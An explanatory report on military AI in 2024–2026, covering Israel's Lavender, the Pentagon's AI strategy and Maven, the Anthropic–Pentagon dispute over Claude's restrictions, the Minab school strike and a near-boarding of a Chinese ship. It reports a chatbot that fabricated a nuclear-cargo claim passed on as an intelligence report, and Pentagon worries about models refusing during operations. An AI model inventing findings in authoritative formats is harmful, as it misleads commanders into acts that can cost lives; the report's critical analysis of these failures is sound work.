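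More than a dozen people familiar with the systems spoke to the Post, many of them anonymously. They described checks that lasted from three minutes to five hours. Two of them said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any confirmation, and another person said that at times it was enough for the target to be male. These accounts support part of Abraham's report, although some of the same people may have spoken to both Abraham and the Post.

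The IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that the tools select targets autonomously. It says they help analysts find relevant information. It also says that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing the likely harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch agrees that the tools are not autonomous weapons, but it could not establish when the IDF used them or what other intelligence the IDF used alongside them.

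Much of the disagreement is therefore about practice, because the army describes its rules and the witnesses describe hasty checks. A human was formally in the loop in both versions. But if an officer spent 20 seconds confirming only that the target was male, the army had in practice delegated to Lavender the judgement of whether he was a militant, since a man's sex is almost no evidence of that. The witnesses' accounts are credible enough to show that such checks probably happened, but not how often.

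A shortage of staff alone doesn't explain very short checks. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the targeting centre. If each worked eight hours a day, there were more than five hours of staff time for every target struck in the first 35 days. That time also had to cover finding targets and rejecting bad ones, and some checks may have taken place elsewhere. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests other likely reasons, including automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue. One member of the targeting division told +972 Magazine that staff felt judged by how many targets they produced.

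### Whether more data changed the judgement

Before 7 October, more data did not change the judgement that Hamas was deterred. During the war, the tools' clearest effect was to produce more targets. The tools probably improved some individual findings, such as the buried rockets. The army says they also made its strikes more accurate, but it has published no comparison with the older methods. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser who wants Western armies to adopt AI, told the Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but not, he thought, the quality.

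Commanders did change how many civilian deaths they would accept in a strike, but this was a policy decision rather than something they learned from the data. Mimran said the limit in 2014 had been one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group, cites soldiers who put the limit in this war at about 15 for a low-level militant. The army says it assesses each strike individually and follows the law.

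More data could also make a judgement worse. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to estimate civilian harm from a campaign against about 50 buildings. The analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby tower and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, a building showed green and could go to a commander for a decision. But if two of a district's ten equal-sized buildings were full and eight were empty, the average would be 20% and all ten would show green. The count also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died, and Israel had cut Gaza's electricity lines. The soldier thought calling residents would have taken far longer but been more accurate.

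## 2025 and 2026: how Maven and chatbots became daily tools of American command

In January 2026 the Pentagon set out to give all three million of its civilian and military staff access to AI models, at every level of secrecy. Israel's targeting centre, by comparison, had about 300 soldiers. Besides the Maven Smart System, American commands already used large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to search and summarise documents. One was Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir had built into Maven.

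### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, announced the plan in a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and named seven projects. Each project had a single leader, who had to report progress monthly and show users a first version within six months.

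| Project | Aim |
| --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways to fight with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations of war against enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
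| Project Grant | Make deterrence more flexible and its results easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Give all staff access to leading AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build AI agents for office work |

The memo was also meant to enforce the data decrees of 2021, which offices had found hard to carry out. Every part of the department had 30 days to deliver a catalogue of its data and of the connections through which other systems could read it. The same deadline applied to intelligence data. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office could now order the release of any data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refused had seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael.

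Michael would also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which could waive any requirement not in a statute. The memo listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", alongside contracting and hiring. It argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. The memo did not distinguish between Agent Network and a chatbot that drafts letters. Its argument is reasonable for the chatbot, because mistakes are easy to correct, but much less so for Agent Network.

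Some of the orders encouraged dependence on AI. The department would decide which systems to keep funding mainly by how much people used them and how they affected missions. Exercises that did not "meaningfully incorporate" AI could lose funding. An exercise without the software is the most direct test of dependence, but planners would now have to justify funding one.

Other orders in the memo could have reduced dependence. Programme managers had to buy systems whose parts another company could replace without the main contractor's help. New models also had to reach users within 30 days of their public release. Frequent replacement would make dependence on one model less likely, but staff would have to keep relearning where the current model made mistakes.

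### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

GenAI.mil is the department's central website for AI tools. By September 2026 it offered models from OpenAI and xAI as well as Google's Gemini, according to ExecutiveGov. The department was also moving an older tool for searching its policies onto the site. The three million figure in the memo is a target for access, not a count of users.

Classified work takes place on separate networks. In March 2026 Anthropic was the only company whose models the Pentagon had deployed there, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported deal for xAI's Grok in February and agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. OpenAI made its own deal after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic failed. *Pentagon Reaches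 AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) also names Google and SpaceX as part of the May announcement.

Even after an agreement was signed, a model could not be used until the system had approval to operate. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said this approval could take up to 18 months, though officials were trying to shorten the process.

### How Maven spread

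On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the Army would manage the contracts and that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would take over supervision from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. The Pentagon expected to complete the change by 30 September, but whether it did is unconfirmed.

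Maven had more than 20,000 active users by then, four times as many as two years earlier. They made up less than 1% of the department's staff but included people in every combatant command. The ceiling on Palantir's main Maven contract had risen from $480 million in May 2024 to $1.3 billion a year later.

Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that staff had used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This is some evidence for the simplest explanation of dependence, that a command relies on Maven because it has withdrawn its old tools. But the range is wide, and it is unclear from published accounts whether any of the older systems remain as backups.

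Terrill reports in Military Times that the Marine Corps replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. These reports are a unit's regular account of where it is, what it is doing and what it needs. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a training summit in August. Until 1 October, only certain commands had access, and only through a network for secret material. A new licence then opened Maven to every command, including the reserves, on any network they were authorised to use.

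The announcement encouraged each command to choose someone to lead the change, but access came before the implementation plan, which was promised for later. The lack of a plan may not matter much while the network is working, but in a war an enemy would try to cut it. The Marines would then need to report by radio, much as STRATCOM's missile warning crews could fall back on voice.

In March Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the geospatial agency, said that by June Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with no person involved in preparing or distributing it. If this went ahead, the agency formally delegated to Maven the judgement analysts used to make about whether a finding was sound enough to send. A commander could still reject a report, but would be the first person to examine it.

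### Tools built during the war

Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo, shows how quickly staff can add to Maven. During the war with Iran, the command put data scientists and engineers on its operations floor for the first time. Staff brought problems to these specialists, who had 24 hours to build a first working version of a tool. They built about 33 in the first two weeks, according to The Vanguard USA, which relays an interview the command's chief data and AI officer gave to DefenseScoop.

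One tool summarised diplomatic cables that might affect the command's access to bases or airspace. Another used aircraft and cargo data to summarise the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds. The officer said this used to take four to five hours of staff time. About half the tools were still in use by the autumn.

Most of the published gains from Maven come from the people who run it.

| Claim | Who made it | What is needed to judge it |
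| --- | --- | --- |
| Maven can recommend 1,000 targets an hour | Whitworth | How many recommendations are correct |
| Maven helped to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours | Defence officials | How many targets planners had already chosen, and what staff could have done without Maven |
| Maven processes about six million pages of text a day | Defence officials | What it misses or misreads |
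| A daily summary takes 15 seconds instead of four to five staff hours | Transportation Command | How often it is wrong, and how long people spend checking it |

Hitting 2,000 targets in 96 hours means about 21 an hour. If Maven can recommend 1,000 an hour, something else, such as approvals, aircraft or weapons, must have limited the number of strikes.

Producing the daily summary appears to be about 1,000 times faster. If an officer spent half an hour checking the summary against its sources, it would be eight to ten times faster, which is still a large saving. Without the check, the command would also lose what someone learns by reading the sources, such as which of them disagree.

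Building tools quickly and discarding half is a sensible way to find out what staff need, but the surviving tools soon become hard to remove because other people build on them. Transportation Command's data now appear on the dashboard of Central Command's commander through live links, which replaced slides and emails. These links prevent copying mistakes, but they also remove the person who used to copy the numbers and might have noticed an error.

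### Why classified data make a system harder to replace

Each link, correction and stored prompt makes Maven more useful, and a competitor would have to reproduce them. If each of Maven's 20,000 users corrected one label or record on each of 250 working days, the system would accumulate five million corrections in a year. Because the data are secret, most of them stay inside one platform, where other companies can't use them to train and test their products. A competitor must get security clearances and permission before it can start.

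Training a language model on secret material would make that material harder to control than giving it to the model for a particular task. When a model only reads a document, the surrounding software can withhold anything the user is not cleared to see. Training changes the numbers inside the model that determine its answers, so nobody can simply delete one report afterwards, and the model might reveal a secret to someone who could not have opened the original. The department could keep separate models for different levels of secrecy, but each would need its own training and testing.

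In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing having AI companies train models on classified data. An extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* describes secure environments where companies would train military versions of their models, and warns that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in those models. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would own the data, company staff would need clearances, and the department would first test the models with unclassified data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relies on the MIT Technology Review report and is not independent confirmation.

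By September, officials were describing early use of "military-tuned" models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Companies could have tuned these models on unclassified manuals and exercises. The plan to train models on classified material is well reported, but there is no good evidence yet that anyone has done it.

Outside researchers can test the public version of a model, but they cannot examine a secret version or the prompts that Maven gives it. Even Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, according to an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also could not see the risk score that the military version recorded for each prompt. The Pentagon and the cloud companies tested each new model before approving it.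 The government's capacity for independent testing also shrank. Hegseth had halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, according to a Brennan Center report cited by Tom's Hardware.

### The dispute over Claude's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

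On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for companies that might sabotage government systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, under which the government could declare Claude essential and compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile calling Claude a security risk with calling it essential.

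Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations may go ahead, because a government answers to voters and courts for how it uses force and a supplier does not. No commander could accept having to ask a supplier for permission during an attack, but Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

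The Pentagon also feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. It cited as evidence refusals at another agency and a company executive's questions about Claude's use in an operation. In a memo of 2 March, Michael added that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have very serious consequences, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also responded to Michael's memo, saying that the usage terms were only a contract and that it could not alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

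The California court accepted that answer. The Pentagon dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court found that the refusals had happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

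On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another statute, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Claude could pose a risk, even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the ruling and points out that the majority relied partly on Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates.

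The courts agreed more than the results suggest, because the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motive. But they disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The appeals court attributed the designation to the failed negotiations and found no link to Anthropic's public criticism.

The worry about refusals is reasonable, but any company's language model could refuse a request, and a contract clause does not make a model refuse anything. Testing before deployment and having a second supplier would reduce that risk. Anthropic did have some power over the Pentagon, because it could decline to supply the next version. The Pentagon could have kept using an old Claude model, since a deployed model does not update itself, but that model would soon have fallen short of a strategy that called for new models within 30 days.

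### Removing Claude during the Iran war

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. According to CBS News, she would consider exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative". Her order covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, but that does not mean Claude was running on them.

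*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report published by Military Times, describes staff who were reluctant to comply. Some were moving slowly or preparing to switch back because they expected a settlement. One official said staff now sometimes searched large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a task they had previously given to Claude. Maven also contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. A senior official agreed that developers were frustrated but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

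The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war. When Anthropic asked the appeals court in April to suspend the designation, the court refused, partly because it did not want to manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology" during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The deadline passed at the end of August. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, several people told the BBC in October that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in Maven, where it helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers. The Pentagon then said that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

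Removal therefore took a little over seven months, somewhat longer than the order allowed but much less than the contractor had estimated. The BBC could not establish why the Pentagon missed its deadline. Technical difficulty is one likely reason. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such tools could not simply be plugged in and were hard to remove once integrated. The war and the hope of a settlement also gave people reasons to delay, so the seven months reflect more than the technical work.

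It is also unclear whether the removal was complete. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves room for other uses, though it could also describe a total ban. The BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute, including Mythos, a model especially good at finding software weaknesses.

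The legal dispute was also unresolved in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in October, arguing in a filing that the Pentagon had decided first and supplied its reasons later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

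The return to Excel suggests that some offices had come to depend on Claude, since they could no longer search their data at the usual speed without it. But by its own account, the Pentagon eventually managed without Claude in the war, after signing agreements with several other companies. It seems to have depended more on a capable language model than on Claude in particular. One contractor complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers, but that is not enough evidence to tell whether the replacements did the work as well.

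Replacing Maven would probably be much harder than replacing a language model. While the Pentagon changed language models, the data connections, user accounts and steps for approving a strike stayed in place in Maven. The government owns the platform, which should help if it wants to replace Palantir with another company. But the new company would still have to learn how thousands of connections and locally built tools fit together, and commands would need another way to work in the meantime.

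## 2026: two intelligence errors in the Iran war

By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, every American combatant command had people using Maven. Two serious intelligence errors from the first months of the war later became public. On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A military database still listed the school as part of a naval base. That spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

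### How fast American forces struck

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Defence officials gave a figure of more than 2,000 targets in 96 hours with Maven's help. These figures suggest that the pace fell from about 42 targets an hour on the first day to about 14 over the next three. But the Wall Street Journal put the total for the first days at over 3,000, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, so the pace may have fallen less. Outsiders could hardly have made their own count of the strikes, and none of these figures measures what share of the targets were correct.

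It is also unclear how many of the targets came from Maven. Military Times writes that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, while The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets.

Planners could prepare many targets before the war, so the time to check each one was not limited to the 86 seconds between strikes at a rate of a thousand a day. Suppose that 50 analysts had ten eight-hour days to check 1,000 targets. Each target would get four hours of work, or only 48 minutes if an order to attack sooner left them two days. The real numbers are secret, but Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets.

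### The school in Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's armed forces. The building was once inside the base's perimeter, but Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016, and its play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website.

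Counts of the dead differ. The most detailed comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who gave a final total of 156 in early April, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although several reports call the school a girls' school. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, published by The Straits Times.

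Other totals are higher. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Somebody may have confused the two figures, since 168 is the total in one report and the number of children in the other. The lower figures seem more reliable because the prosecutor's breakdown adds up and two other counts are close to it, although all three may draw on the same local records.

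### The old record and the missed checks

A preliminary military investigation found in March that the United States had carried out the strike. Sources told CNN that Central Command had based its coordinates on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

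The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, The Decoder reports. But the tool was not linked to the military's official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. The database's automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the record. The Pentagon's 2021 orders to share data were meant to solve this problem, and sharing the analyst's note might have saved more than 150 lives.

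The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. Newer pictures would have helped, but someone also had to check the existing ones to see whether the building was still military.

Sources told CNN that important databases also carried a more general warning that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. The sources said senior commanders approved strikes anyway for "expediency", including the one that hit the school. Commanders could also have ordered target vetting, an optional check in which staff verify the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not known whether it ordered this vetting. Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had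 no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

According to Bloomberg's sources, investigators found that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. That would be automation bias, with staff treating the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir may be right about the software, but a user who saw a target on the screen could easily have assumed that some part of the system had checked it.

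This is a little hard to reconcile with CNN's report. If the databases flagged their data as old, staff did not need Maven to find that out. The warning may have covered thousands of records without identifying the worst ones, or it may never have reached the people working in Maven. Staff could also have easily ignored a warning attached to nearly every record, because heeding it would have meant postponing much of the opening attack.

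### What is still secret about the strike

Those who blame people and those who blame AI are often talking about different stages of the work. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because people had given Maven outdated data. Bloomberg's sources say that over-reliance on AI contributed. Both can be true, since outdated data would explain how the mistake arose and over-reliance on AI would explain why nobody caught it.

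The evidence that AI chose the school is much weaker. EconoTimes writes that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target, but other summaries of Bloomberg's reporting mention only over-reliance. Military Times describes Claude as ranking targets by importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. If it did this for the school, the draft would presumably have been a sound argument for attacking a naval base, and a lawyer could not have found the error without checking the site itself. It has not been made public whether such a draft existed, whether the screen showed the age of the record, or how long the person who approved the strike spent on the decision.

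The Pentagon's investigation could answer some of these questions. According to lawmakers, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July a US official told CNN that it was delayed by the need to examine failures that went back years. By October, Bloomberg's sources said that the report had been nearly complete for several months but that the Pentagon intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force the report's release.

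The secrecy also affected commanders who were still choosing targets. Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. The Pentagon had also not asked the DIA for the third stage of its usual post-strike review, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. One official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, but another CNN source said both could have gone ahead. Either way, units that might have been using equally old records in March had little chance to learn from the mistake.

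Outside bodies made legal judgements without waiting for the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission's later report, which is not binding, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people.

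### The new checks in Maven

After the strike, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target. A source told Bloomberg that the tools look for facts that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Speaking to the Los Angeles Times, some targeting experts proposed a similar check, in which software would compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

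This is a sensible use of software, because comparing a thousand records with maps, school websites and old notes is tedious. At Minab, even a simple comparison with public information might have been enough to catch the error. But software can compare only the information it has access to. If the analyst's 2019 note is still in a tool with no link to the target database, a second review of that database will not find it.

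The benefit also depends on whether people keep checking. Suppose 20 targets in a list of 1,000 are wrong, the software catches 90% of them, and human reviewers catch 75%. Reviewers alone would leave five errors, and the software alone would leave two. If both checked every target and their misses were independent, they would leave an average of one error for every two such lists. But staff who had seen the software catch 18 errors might reasonably decide to check only the targets it flagged, which would leave two errors in each list. In the Minab case, according to Bloomberg's sources, staff had trusted Maven to find such problems before it had these tools, so they would probably trust it more once it had them. No test results for the tools have been published.

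### The Chinese ship

CNN reported the second error on 18 September 2026, in an article by Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The account relies on four anonymous sources. Other news organisations mostly repeated it, so their reports do not confirm it independently. The sequence appears to have been as follows:

1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
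2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it.
3. The chatbot's answer combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated across the military.
5. Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and military aircraft took off.
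6. Shortly before the operation began, officials looked more closely at the report, found that a chatbot had helped to produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

Accounts differ on the third step. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave the chatbot both the secret and the public material, while Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the bot combined them. An analyst who supplied the documents could have reread them to check the answer. If the chatbot found some of them itself, the analyst may not have known which ones it had used. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, or what the ship was carrying.

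One source said the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship would certainly have caused a serious dispute, and shots might have been fired, but nobody can know whether war would have followed. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's request for comment, and that Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP. There is no known official confirmation or denial.

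### Why a familiar format was convincing

Commanders treated the report as accurate, and it was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Trusting reports in this format was reasonable when only a trained person could produce one. The writer had to spend time going through the sources, so the format was some evidence that somebody had read them. It stopped being evidence of this once a chatbot could produce the same format from its own answer, but readers had no reason to notice the change.

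People also know what to do next when a report arrives in a standard format. After a report that a ship is carrying nuclear components, crews prepare to board it, as they have practised many times, and each person can do their own job correctly without asking how the analyst knew. NORAD's filler messages caused trouble in June 1980 for much the same reason, as they had the format of an attack warning.

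The report probably looked stronger because it drew on both public documents and intercepted signals, which a reader may take for two independent confirmations. But if the claim that the ship was carrying nuclear components appeared in neither, it came only from the chatbot. The officials who stopped the boarding discovered the chatbot's role only when they looked more closely, so the report evidently did not make it obvious. A report could guard against this by quoting the passage that supports its main conclusion and stating where AI was used.

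Sometimes the reader cannot see the original. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress in May that his troops had used AI "bots" during the war to convert top secret intelligence into a secret version within seconds, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). They did this to share it with drone operators, who presumably lacked clearance for the top secret version and so could not have compared the two if a bot had changed the meaning.

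One of CNN's sources said that fabrications like the ship report had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but gave no number. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* cites a Pentagon count that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If they entered 20 million prompts and one in a million led to a false report that somebody acted on, there would be 20 such cases. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government worked under different rules, with no common standard for verifying what the AI tools produced.

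### Where a person could have stopped each error

People had several chances to stop both errors, and most of the checks would not have needed special technical knowledge.

| Opportunity | Minab school | Chinese ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First look at the evidence | An analyst noticed the change in 2019, but the note did not reach the target database | The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the other sources |
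| Before others relied on it | Staff who reviewed the building could have corrected the record | A second analyst could have asked which source supported the claim |
| When commanders used it | They could have heeded the warnings about old data or ordered target vetting | They could have asked for the evidence before sending aircraft |
| Just before the attack or boarding | No reported check found the mistake | Officials examined the report and called off the boarding |

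The ship was a single case, and the consequences of a wrong report were obvious. It was natural for someone senior to ask for the evidence, and a boarding takes long enough to organise that the answer could still affect the decision. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets that day and looked like a routine part of a naval base. A commander with time for ten difficult questions would have had little reason to ask one about that building. Review by senior people therefore works best for unusual decisions and is a poor safeguard against an ordinary-looking mistake in a long list.

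The check still came only just in time, as aircraft were already in the air. It is not known what made the officials look again. If they just happened to be curious, the next false report might not be caught.

### Final decisions and the approval button

Cooper has said that AI helps his staff process large amounts of information quickly, but that humans have the final say on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. They are probably right, and no public evidence suggests that software launched the missiles on its own. But people also made the decisions about the ship, and in both cases they were deciding about something that did not exist, a naval facility at Minab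 and a nuclear cargo on the ship.

In September 2026, witnesses raised this problem before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

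The commission opened with an example from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison saw the evidence first-hand and had the authority to act on it. Someone approving a Tomahawk strike from a screen has the same authority, but will see a pupil in the playground only if somebody opens a recent image that shows one.

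Using less software is not always safer. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the commission that AI could help to verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, the kind of checking needed at Minab. He also pointed out that people set the rules beforehand, including how much civilian harm to accept. There was caution about AI within the military too. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said at a conference that troops had to be "very careful" about using it in lethal operations. It is not public whether he knew at the time about the ship report, which came from an analyst in his own command.

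The assurance that a human decides would be more convincing if the Pentagon could show, for example, how long the approver had the target open, which underlying sources they looked at and how often they refused. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards, and warned that this is difficult with some systems. According to Newsit, a source told CNN that there was no real guidance on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

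Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties state whether AI contributed to an incident. The Pentagon would struggle to determine this now. In May, its inspector general found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding the platform that managed the data.

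## 2018 to 2026: AI in nuclear warning, and the pledges of human control

By 2026 Maven had users in every American combatant command, including STRATCOM, but that does not mean it processed missile warnings. It is hard to establish what AI does in nuclear warning, partly because experts use "AI" to refer to very different programs.

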